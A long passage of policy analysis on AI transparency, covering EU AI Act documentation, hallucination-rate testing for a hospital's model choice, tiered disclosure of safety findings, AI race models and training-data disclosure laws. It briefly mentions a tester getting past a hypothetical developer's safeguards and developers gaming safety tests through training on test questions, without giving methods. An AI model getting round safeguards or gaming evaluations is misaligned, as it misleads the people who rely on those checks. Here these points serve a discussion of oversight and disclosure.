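| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |

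The form does not explain each mark, but the recipients' tasks suggest some reasons. Only downstream providers need integration instructions, because the authorities do not build products. The AI Office supervises the models themselves, and EU law uses training compute to identify the most capable ones, so the office needs a fairly exact figure. A rough figure is enough for national authorities, which mainly want to check high-risk systems that one company has built on another's model. A firm choosing a model would gain almost nothing from the compute figure, while a competitor could use it to estimate the developer's costs.

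Annex XII of the EU AI Act requires the number of parameters, but the form in the code of practice gives downstream providers only one of eight ranges. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a downstream firm could insist on the exact number. This would seldom be worth the effort, because another item on the form already describes the hardware the firm needs.

The restriction in the last row is the hardest to defend. A Danish hospital would like to know whether the training data included medical text in Danish. The form reserves this information for the authorities and gives the hospital only broad categories, such as web crawling or user data. One defence is that a description of training data predicts a model's behaviour poorly, as Guha and colleagues argued. If so, the hospital needs the results of tests in Danish, but the form has no item for test results, even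 though Article 53 requires developers to keep them for the authorities.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires developers that have signed the code to give downstream providers, on request, any further information those providers need to understand the model's relevant limitations or comply with the AI Act. Developers normally have 14 days to supply it and may withhold trade secrets. Two weeks is acceptable for a firm comparing models but too slow for one whose product has started making dangerous mistakes. Developers must also update the documentation when a model changes and keep old versions for ten years. The chapter does not require them to warn anyone before an update, so a firm that wants notice has to negotiate it.

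### Stronger rights for high-risk systems

Companies that build high-risk systems will be able to demand more from their model suppliers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the July amendments, requires such a company and its supplier to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act.

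The regulation also covers a company that turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing, unless the provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Breaching either duty can lead to a fine. A list of known failures is much more useful than most of Annex XII to a company deciding what to test and which uses to allow.

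These rights do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A tool that summarises patient records may fall outside these rules. Under the regulation, AI used solely for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component of a product unless its failure would endanger health. A hospital that describes its summaries as a way to save time would still have to consider whether an omission, such as a missing allergy, could endanger a patient.

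### A hospital chooses a model

Suppose a hospital wants to build a tool that summarises patient records for doctors on the night shift and answers their questions. Because the hospital is building the tool itself, it is a downstream provider as well as a deployer. If it bought a finished product, the rights under Article 53 would belong to the seller. The hospital is choosing between two models that cost about the same, and both developers list summarising documents as an intended use. The documents required by Annex XII give it little reason to prefer either model.

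One number from an outside tester could settle the choice. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. The test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis, and its subjects include health and law. The company calls the result the hallucination rate and calculates it as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

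The rates for leading models differed widely in autumn 2026. The company's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
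|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

If a doctor asks for the usual dose of a rare drug and the model doesn't know it, these rates suggest that the first model would invent a dose more often than not, while the last would nearly always decline to give one. If the two models are otherwise equal, the hospital should choose the last. It also needs to know which effort setting the tester used, because Gemini 4 Carbon's rate differs between medium and high.

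A developer's own accuracy score could have misled the hospital. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages developers to train models to attempt every question. In April 2026 it found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The hallucination rate can mislead too, because it leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy on the current test, 79%, and the best net score, 67, which is correct answers minus incorrect ones. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was about 57%, because those 12 were among the 21 in every hundred that it didn't answer correctly. An imaginary model that answered only half the questions correctly and 4% of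 the rest wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 4%. It would be wrong on 2% of all questions and leave 48% open or partly answered. A doctor who can look things up may prefer the imaginary model, while one who cannot may get more help from Claude Fable 5.2.

The test also leaves out most of what the hospital wants the tool to do. Its questions require a model to recall facts, whereas a model summarising a record is given the text. The worst mistakes in a summary are omitting something important and attributing one patient's result to another, and a model that readily declines questions it can't answer may still make them. The hallucination rate is therefore better evidence about whether to let doctors ask the tool general medical questions than about whether it can summarise. Artificial Analysis lists a closer test, MLCR-AA, in which models combine information from long, fragmented medical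 records. But that test is based on the work of people who review insurance and healthcare claims, and they need different facts from a doctor on a night shift.

No public test covers this hospital's abbreviations, forms and instructions to the model, so the hospital has to run its own test. If its doctors check 300 summaries against the original records and find no dangerous omissions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At 50,000 summaries a year, that would mean up to about 500 dangerous omissions, so the doctors need to keep checking samples after the tool goes into use.

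The hospital would also have to repeat its test before moving to a new version. Claude Opus had a rate of 36% in April, and a newer version had a rate of 50% in October. Artificial Analysis changed its questions in between, so the new questions may account for some of the rise, but the hospital could not safely assume that the newer model would guess less.

### What builders of multi-agent systems ask for

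The hospital might divide the work among several AI agents, with one fetching documents, another writing the summary and a third checking it. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* reports what people who build such systems want to know, based on interviews with 13 employees of one large technology company. All 13 had built multi-agent tools and used them in their daily work, and eight had technical jobs.

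Some of the information builders wanted has to come from the model's developer. One builder said that companies announce everything a product can do but very rarely "all the things that it can't do". Another valued model cards that describe the training data, likely biases, and the uses for which a model works well or badly. Builders in the survey by Smith and colleagues also wanted to know how confident a system is.

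The interviewees wanted a log of each run for finding faults. It would record what information an agent fetched, which tool it picked and why, and what the agents passed to one another. If a summary omits an allergy, the hospital can use the log to check whether the first agent never fetched the letter that mentioned it or the second agent left it out. The developer's documentation would not contain this, because the mistake happened inside the hospital's own system. The hospital can keep most of the log itself but depends on the developer for the rest, such as the exact version of the model and whether a safety filter altered the answer.

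The "catch-22" of the title is that transparency matters for long-term trust, but new customers first want proof that a system works and may ask about transparency only once they rely on it. Another interviewee said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late, because nobody can reconstruct a log the system never kept. A hospital should therefore require logging when it buys or builds the tool.

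The study's thirteen participants all worked at one company, and the researchers found some of them through other participants. Their employer could also give them more technical help than most hospitals have. The study is therefore better evidence of what experienced builders notice than of what a typical downstream provider needs.

### What only deployers know

Developers, auditors and public agencies also need information from deployers. For example, the maker of the municipality's recruitment tool could not have learned from the software alone how the municipality would use it.

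Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can say in advance what would make a general-purpose model fair, because fairness depends on where people use it. They therefore want deployers to disclose what people use a system for, which social groups its users belong to, and how it stores and uses personal information to tailor its answers.

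Deployers could share data on social groups only with auditors and agencies, while telling the public what type of personalisation a system uses and letting each user see the details about themselves. Raman and colleagues think that disclosing use cases poses little risk to consumers, though companies may regard their use cases as sensitive.

A model's use, such as summarising patient records, should determine both how to test it and how many failures to tolerate. Data on groups can show where a system works less well. For example, models that detect melanoma are often more accurate on lighter skin. In a hospital, the users are doctors, but a bad summary would harm patients, who may never see the tool. The hospital should therefore compare omissions across groups of patients, because a disclosure about users alone would not show whether summaries are worse for some patients than for others.

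Raman and colleagues also ask model suppliers to disclose who builds on their models. Otherwise the supplier and the deployer can blame each other for a biased product, and outsiders cannot tell whether several products fail for the same reason. Rare failures are also hard to recognize from a single deployment. Suppose a model makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 20,000 summaries, and 200 hospitals each produce 10,000 summaries a year. Each hospital would see the mistake about once every two years and might dismiss it as a fluke. A developer or agency that received reports from all of them would see about 100 cases a year.

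Collecting data on social groups can put people at risk, including non-citizens and gay or transgender people who have reasons to conceal their identity. Raman and colleagues would limit who can collect and see the data. Similarly, the July 2026 regulation lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct serious bias, but forbids them to pass the data on. A hospital could still report that its summaries omit more for one group than for another without sharing anyone's record, but the regulation does not require it to check for such differences.

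The AI Act gives agencies that enforce rights such as non-discrimination partial access to what deployers know. These agencies can ask the authority that supervises AI products for documents, and that authority must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The power covers only documents created or kept under the Act. If the Act did not require the hospital to record which patients its summaries failed, there may be no record to request.

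Raman and colleagues accept that a full inventory of private companies' uses would face practical and legal obstacles, given that American federal agencies have had trouble listing their own. They suggest concentrating on high-risk fields, but they have not tested whether disclosure by deployers makes systems fairer. The case for reporting failures to developers is simpler, because a developer cannot correct a fault it doesn't know about. Article 53 does not require downstream providers to send such reports, but the hospital and the developer could agree to reporting in the contract that gives the hospital notice of updates.

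## Reasons to tell some recipients and not others

A hospital can tell a model's developer that a summary left out an allergy, but it can't publish the patient's record. Developers also have good reasons to keep some facts from some people. They often present these as reasons to keep the facts from everyone, although each reason applies only to certain recipients.

### Whom each reason excludes

Some technical details could help attackers if published. Larkfield should therefore not yet publish the phrasing that defeats its safeguards or the details of the three unfixed software flaws. But the makers of the software need a full description of the flaws, and an evaluator who tests the safeguards needs the phrasing. Anthropic divided its information this way in April 2026, when it announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in common software.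 *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that the company published the warning and some test scores but handled the unpatched flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the people who can repair a flaw learn of it before the public does.

Another reason to limit disclosure is that some details, such as where Larkfield stores its model's weights and which employees can access them, could help a thief steal the weights. Customers and the public don't need these details, but government security officials may need them to help protect the weights, and an evaluator may need them to judge whether the protection is adequate. These recipients could read the most sensitive pages at Larkfield's office, so that there are no extra copies to steal.

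Trade secrecy protects a company from its competitors, who can read anything the public can. It is a poor reason to refuse a regulator or a university group that has agreed to keep the information confidential. The software firm is a harder case, because a customer may also be developing a rival product. Larkfield could reasonably keep the design of its testing tools from the firm, but sharing the figure of seven networks out of twenty would not reveal its methods. Companies still use the trade secrecy argument broadly, and it has featured in a constitutional challenge to a law requiring disclosures about training data.

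Developers are also the people best placed to cheat on safety tests. If Larkfield published its twenty mock networks, rivals could train their models on them. Larkfield might even train its own models on them by accident, if it later collected web pages that described them. This is a reason to keep the networks from the public, but not from the university group. An outside evaluator who designs new networks has the same reason to keep them from Larkfield.

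Privacy can exclude recipients whom the other reasons would allow. Suppose Larkfield checked its safeguards using real customers' conversations. The regulator needs to know how often the safeguards failed, and privacy is rarely a reason to withhold totals like this. It doesn't need to know who typed each request unless it is investigating a particular case.

Finally, a document may help someone sue. Larkfield's admission that it had only nine days for the test could be evidence for a company that later suffers an attack. Larkfield would most like to keep the admission from courts and victims, who need it to settle who was at fault. A company's wish to avoid lawsuits is therefore usually not a reason for the public to accept secrecy. The exception is where fear of lawsuits would stop developers from testing at all, which Kolt and colleagues tried to prevent with limited protection from liability.

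### What rivals learn

Few disclosure rules are meant to inform rival developers, but rivals read what a company publishes and sometimes act on it quickly. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Larkfield's rivals would similarly learn from its improvement from one network to seven that they may be falling behind.

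Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a mathematical model to show how such knowledge can be dangerous. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

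A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

If everyone's capability is public, the second-placed team can threaten to overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions. The leader has to reduce its precautions until overtaking is no longer worth the risk for the second team. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by e, capped at 1. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 allows complete safety. If teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions, and most of the danger comes from races in which every team is weak.

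The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | High enmity (e = 1, µ = 2) | Lower enmity (e = 0.5, µ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

No disclosure policy could put real companies in the top row, because they already know a good deal about their own models. Policy should therefore compare companies knowing only their own capability with companies knowing everyone's. Making capabilities public raises the risk in the first column and lowers it in the second, where cutting corners also has more effect on who wins. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception and add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust.

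The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, that a disaster harms every team equally. A company that expected other people to suffer most of the damage would have less reason to be careful, whatever it knew about its rivals.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck sometimes lets the weaker one win. In the model, states compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but take more risks to get ahead when they learn that they are close. The first effect is usually larger, so public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge, except where a small lead makes victory almost certain. Ignorance of a rival's progress can also start a race. Albert Einstein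 later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

Other work also gives reasons both for and against letting rivals see each other's progress. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe actions moved people ahead faster but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied, and people who fell behind acted less safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports an earlier finding that a moratorium is stable in more situations when countries are unsure who is ahead. By contrast, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals see a company's internal progress only after a delay, and this delay makes breaking an agreement to slow down more tempting. A leader may even want to share information with a rival. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader gives a laggard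 technical discoveries in return for a promise not to pursue one kind of technology.

Ding more directly models the choice that Larkfield faces, in which a laboratory has proof that its AI model is dangerous and must decide whether to warn the public. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

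In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such proof publish it, compared with 28% of others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. If laboratories can also use a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. The share of advanced laboratories that warn someone rises to 31%, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. The inputs are invented, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict its size. In the model, public warnings alone still make accidents less likely, provided the laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too. With subsidies or good publicity as added rewards, this reduction is no longer guaranteed, because they can encourage warnings that provoke too much racing.

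Larkfield plans to start selling access to its model in six weeks, and rivals can then test it themselves. Fear of a race could therefore justify a short delay in publishing the figure of seven networks, but not permanent secrecy. That fear is a better reason to withhold progress on a model that the company will only use internally. It does not justify withholding the figure from a regulator or evaluator who can keep it confidential.

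### When secrecy hides poor decisions

A company may give a respectable reason for secrecy when its real reason is embarrassment. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) examines this for software that makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire. In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, who often can't see how well the agent is doing the job. The paper treats the companies and agencies that build or use such software as agents of the public. These agents may spend too little on accuracy, or reduce only the mistakes that people notice. They then have an incentive to hide this, and can do so by claiming that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people game the system.

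The two legal scholars would therefore start with information that, in their view, raises neither concern. This information, which they call an error profile, shows how often the software wrongly grants or refuses something, overall and for different groups. For example, the COMPAS program, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had similar overall error rates for black and white defendants, but its mistakes more often counted against black defendants and in favour of white ones.

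Such a pattern would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. Unless the company could justify the errors, it would have to disclose more, in stages. A company that could not produce an error profile for an important system would already have failed the minimum standard. Cofone and Strandburg regard disclosure to the public as the gold standard, but would give only auditors, an expert agency or a court the details that invite cheating or copying.

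The profile also helps test the company's excuses for secrecy. Software that is often wrong probably contains little worth copying, so trade secrecy is a weak defence for it. Accurate software is usually hard to game, even when its rules are public. For example, a charity could announce that it hires people who have volunteered for ten hours a week over five years, because few people would do that just to get the job. A rule that required only ten hours in total would be easy to game, but it would also select many unsuitable people.

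Cofone and Strandburg say their argument covers generative AI, but with other measures in place of simple error rates. Larkfield's safeguards fit the original version, based on error rates, fairly well because they either block a request or allow it. They can wrongly block a security engineer testing her own network, or wrongly help an attacker. The engineer is a paying customer and will complain, while the attacker's victims may never find out which model he used. Larkfield therefore has a reason to tolerate more wrongly allowed requests than the public would want, the kind of distortion Cofone and Strandburg predict.

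Suppose the safeguards block 99% of attack requests in English but only 80% in Danish. Under this approach, Larkfield would have to justify the difference or disclose more about how it trained and tested the safeguards. But if it published the error profile, attackers would learn that requests in Danish are more likely to get through. The regulator and evaluators should therefore see the figures for each language first, and the public should see them once Larkfield has fixed the problem.

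The method works less well for dangerous abilities. When the model broke into seven of the twenty networks, it was doing what the testers asked, so that result is not an error rate. Cofone and Strandburg treat high accuracy as a sign that the public has less need to check how a company designed its system, but a model that could break into all twenty networks would need more oversight than one that failed every time. Many other tasks, such as writing an essay, have no agreed right answer to count errors against.

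For foundation models, the most useful part of the argument is therefore that a company that wants to withhold a fact should have to explain why a particular recipient can't have it. In Ding's model, the most advanced laboratories withhold the most because they have a lead to protect, so regulators should not assume that every secretive company is hiding a problem.

### The Seoul commitments and information before training

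In May 2024, sixteen companies, including some from the United States and China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In those cases, they would give fuller information to "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

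Under this proportionality clause, commercial sensitivity alone doesn't justify withholding something from the public. The company must compare the harm from publication with the benefit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* called the transparency commitment limited because of the exception. The clause's main weakness is that each company makes the comparison itself, with no designated reviewer. It also doesn't cover what should happen when the people in danger live abroad. If Larkfield's model could break into another country's power network, it might not be enough for Larkfield to tell its own government.

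Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, applied the clause to eight kinds of information that a company could share before it trains a frontier model. Early notice would let governments prepare defences and evaluators reserve staff. Giving this notice should also take the company little effort, because it already has the information.

| Information | What recipients could do with it | Why a company might withhold it from the public | Belfield's view |
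|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Prepare tests and public services | Rivals could change their plans | Weigh costs against benefits |
| Training compute | See whether legal thresholds apply | It hints at costs and performance | Weigh costs against benefits |
| Training data | Look for dangerous material, such as biological sequences | The data may be valuable or lead to lawsuits | Weigh costs against benefits |
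| Expected capability | Prepare for new risks | It hints at performance | Weigh costs against benefits |
| Monitoring during training | Check that the company would notice surprises | It could reveal security weaknesses | Share with care |
| Location of the computers | Know where training happens and protect it | It could help attackers and rivals | Full details only to trusted actors where publication adds risk |
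| Security measures | Help the company protect the model | It could reveal weaknesses | Public assurance, with details for trusted actors |
| Evaluators and their time and resources | Judge how thorough the testing will be | Few reasons | Suitable for the public |

Belfield doesn't settle the balance for the first four items, so his list is more useful as an agenda for negotiations than as a set of rules. The risk of a race counts most against publishing exact dates and expected capability, since rivals can use both to judge how much they need to hurry. Companies can often avoid the problem by being less precise in public. Larkfield, for example, could announce that training will end in the second half of the year and tell only its evaluators the week. Secrecy about location is becoming less useful, because the largest computing sites and their power supplies are getting easier to identify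 from satellite images and other public sources.

Some of these facts are more useful together. Compute, training time, the amount of data and expected capability should be roughly consistent with each other, because models improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute and data. If a company announced an enormous training run but expected only a modest improvement, Belfield would want someone to ask why. This comparison requires all four figures, so a company that withheld two of them, even with a good reason for each, could leave the public unable to check the others.

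### Trusting the people who know more

Tiered disclosure lets dangerous or valuable information reach people who can use it. Without it, Larkfield would have to either publish the flaws where attackers could read about them or hide them from the people who could fix them. The main objection is that everyone else must trust the recipients. An auditor may go easy on the company that pays it, and a regulator may become too friendly with the industry or punish a company for political reasons. Outsiders can check little of what the recipients do, as the secret federal review of new models shows.

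Cofone and Strandburg concede that each intermediary creates a new principal-agent problem. They suggest that expert agencies are best suited to checking private companies, while independent auditors can check companies or governments as long as someone monitors who funds them. Even when the recipients are honest, a company can use confidential channels for information it could safely have published, and journalists and researchers then lose the chance to find something the regulator missed.

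A published summary reduces the need for trust. Larkfield could publish the number of networks, the length of the test and the fact that one tester got past the safeguards, and withhold the phrasing. Readers would know that a fuller report exists and could press the regulator to explain its response. A company can still write a misleading summary, so someone who has read the full report should say publicly whether the summary is fair. The agreements that let evaluators assess a company's redactions partly serve this purpose.

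Specific reasons for redactions also help. A label such as "commercially sensitive" gives a reader nothing to challenge. Larkfield could instead say that it removed an appendix because the appendix describes three unfixed software flaws, and that the software's makers have received it. They could confirm this without revealing the flaws. If a specific reason would itself reveal the secret, Larkfield could give that reason to an evaluator instead.

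Delayed release lets the public check later whether the people with early access acted sensibly. It also gives officials a reason to be careful if they expect the record to come out. Delay doesn't help a customer who needed the information before buying, and without a set end it can become permanent secrecy. Larkfield should therefore tie publication to a date or an event. It could publish the appendix on software flaws a fixed time after the makers release repairs, so that users have a chance to install them. The phrasing that defeats the safeguards is harder to schedule because it might also work on Larkfield's next model, and someone would have to test it on each new version before publishing it.

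## Training data: what each purpose would require

California and the European Union both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Supporters of these laws want to protect privacy and copyright, reduce bias and help customers choose between products. Each purpose requires different information about the data. A novelist wants to know whether a developer used her book, while an auditor worried about bias wants to know the makeup of the whole collection, and a short summary may not include either.

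*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which data transparency laws fall short. The required information may not serve the law's purpose (the specification gap). Companies may publish nothing, or something false, without anyone stopping them (the enforcement gap). Even accurate information may not change anyone's behaviour (the impact gap). The paper also criticises the transparency index of Bommasani, one of its ten authors, for leaving unclear what each of the index's questions about data should achieve.

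### Documents and access

Shen and colleagues separate documents about the data from access to the data itself, and divide each of these further.

| Level | What the recipient gets | What the recipient could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the contents and how the developer processed them | Whether the data includes personal information |
| 1b. Supply chain information | A description of how the developer obtained the data | Whether it bought licences, and who labelled the data |
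| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no for a particular document | Whether one novel is in the data |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, such as a random sample | Roughly how much of the text is in Danish |
| 2c. Full access | All the data for at least one stage of development | Almost anything about the contents |

Even full access to training data does not always replace documentation, because the files would not show whether people had consented to the use of their data or what the workers who labelled it earned.

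Access that suits one purpose can be useless for another. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 billion documents, of which 0.1% are in Danish. A random sample of one million would contain about 1,000 Danish documents, enough for an auditor to estimate their share closely. But any particular document would have only a one in 10,000 chance of being in the sample, so a novelist searching it for her book would almost certainly find nothing, even if the developer had used the book.

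### Four purposes compared

The next table follows Shen and colleagues' analysis for four purposes, with the person who has to make a decision in each case.

| Purpose | Decision-maker | Minimum disclosure | What the law requires | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether one's own data was used | A person deciding whether to complain | Membership access | California: whether the data includes any personal information | Ask the model about oneself, which cannot rule out use; a full check needs the data |
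| Enforcing copyright | An author deciding whether to sue | Membership access | California: whether the data includes protected works, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. EU: a copyright policy and a data summary | Compare the developer's answers with the actual data |
| Checking representativeness | An auditor deciding whether to approve a system | A large random sample, or full access | EU: sufficiently representative data for high-risk systems, once those rules apply | Have someone other than the developer draw the sample |
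| Detecting test questions in the data | A buyer or researcher deciding whether to trust a score | A description of filtering for general assurance; membership access for a check | No specific duty; California asks whether and why the developer cleaned the data | Look for suspicious results on published tests, or search the data |

The novelist might ask the model to recite her book instead of relying on the developer's help, but the result could mislead her. A model can learn from a text without repeating it when asked, and it can join fragments from other texts into a word-for-word copy of a passage that never appeared in its training data.

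She could instead hide an invented sentence, called a canary, in an online edition and later see whether a model completes it. If it does, that would be strong evidence that the developer had used that edition. But this would not help with books already online, and the developer might remove the sentence when cleaning the data.

Membership access would answer her question more directly, though a developer would have to decide what counts as a match. A search for her exact words would miss a paraphrase or a translation. The service would also cost money, and a rival could learn a lot about the developer's sources by asking about millions of documents. Developers could reduce this risk by answering only people who show that they own the work. Even a reliable "yes" would not settle a lawsuit, because it is still disputed whether American copyright law permits training on protected works without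 a licence.

Someone concerned about representativeness may not need the training data at all. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data neither guarantees an unbiased model nor is necessary for one. A developer can, for example, give extra weight to examples from a small group during training. A hospital that wants to know whether a model serves Danish patients well should therefore test it in Danish first. If the model does badly, access to the data becomes more useful for finding out why.

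Test questions are different, because a model that has memorised the answers behaves like one that has worked them out. A tester can avoid much of the problem by writing new questions and keeping them secret, but that does not make scores on tests that are already public more reliable.

### California's twelve topics and the EU's template

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems made available to Californians since January 2022, including free ones. It also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and those built for federal national security purposes.

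Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics it must address:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, how they serve the system's purpose, how many data points they contain and of what types;
- whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
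- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data, when it was collected and first used, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

Only the questions about source, purpose and type require much description. A developer can answer several of the others with "yes" and give the amount of data as a range.

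The bill acquired more purposes as it moved through the legislature, while the disclosure it required became less detailed. An Assembly committee wanted Californians to make informed purchases. A later committee hoped the bill would reduce bias and false answers and ease privacy and copyright problems. The California Labor Federation wanted workers to know what data was used to train systems that might evaluate them. Shen and colleagues found that amendments made in response to opponents' objections reduced the requirement from "a description" to "a high-level summary".

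The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the types of data. This duty began on 2 August 2025. Developers complete a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025 and post it on their websites. Authorities and downstream providers receive separate, confidential documentation.

A common template lets a journalist or campaign group compare developers item by item, but California leaves the format to each company. The state's earlier privacy law also required disclosures without a standard format, and critics called the results "functionally useless". Even with a template, developers can give broad answers, and the EU's public summary does not let authors check whether their work is in the training data.

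### What developers have posted

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted summaries under AB 2013. OpenAI's short summary covers its systems together and lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. In it, the company says that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information and that users can opt out of having their data used. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that OpenAI dates the start of its data collection to around 2018.

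Google's statement is similarly brief and covers products from advertising and search to YouTube and Gemini. Google does acknowledge that some of the data may be protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and that some datasets contain personal information. Anthropic's statement is the most detailed of the three. In it, the company attempts to cover every topic in the law and gives some information on how it acquires and processes data.

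The novelist could not learn from any of the three whether a developer used her book. She probably assumed that companies training on much of the public internet had used some copyrighted works, so Google's statement gives her little reason to change her mind about suing. The summaries are more useful for simpler questions. For instance, a business customer who did not know that OpenAI trains on information from users could learn it from the company's summary and check the opt-out before giving staff access.

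### Enforcement, and the example of food labels

Shen and colleagues think the EU's rule has a much better chance than California's AB 2013 of making companies publish something. The Commission is responsible for enforcing the EU rule and can now fine developers millions of euros. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. The likely route to enforcement is California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty, according to Popular AI.

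A private person can also sue under that law, but only after losing money because of the failure to disclose. The novelist would have to show that the missing summary cost her money, which is harder than showing that the use of her book did. If she won, she could get a court order or her money back, but no penalty. She would usually do better to sue for copyright infringement.

A developer therefore has a reason to say as little as possible. A frank summary could expose it to large copyright or privacy claims, while a missing or vague one risks a modest penalty. A higher penalty for silence would help with missing summaries but not with false ones, which a regulator would still have to detect. Shen and colleagues doubt that existing privacy and consumer agencies have enough AI expertise to do so.

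American food labels are a cautionary example for disclosure rules. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators nevertheless stopped these checks. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

Consumers have no federal right to sue over a false food label, but competitors do. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola for allegedly misleading buyers about the pomegranate juice in one of its drinks, while regulators were investigating POM's own health claims. Rival AI developers might check each other's training-data summaries in the same way, but they may hesitate if their own would not hold up to similar scrutiny.

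Nutrition labels may still be useful despite the food figures. The 48% covers only two vitamins, and a label that misstates vitamin C may still list calories correctly. Two injunctions in a decade is very few, but that count leaves out warnings and negotiation, which regulators can also use.

Anyone with a laboratory can buy a box of cereal and measure its vitamin C, but nobody can measure a training set by paying for a chatbot. Inspection would be easier for AI than for food, however, because there are far fewer large AI developers than packaged foods. An agency with the power to inspect data and a small expert staff could examine every major developer in turn, which food regulators could never do for every label. A duty to disclose training data should therefore come with a right to inspect it.

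### When accurate information changes little

Shen and colleagues give three reasons why little might change even if every developer published a complete and truthful account of its data. The first is that ordinary people could not absorb it. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can explain it to others.

The second is a lack of alternatives. Developers commonly train on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who objects to this may have no good model to switch to. A customer who avoids one company because it used copyrighted books may find that every competitor did the same.

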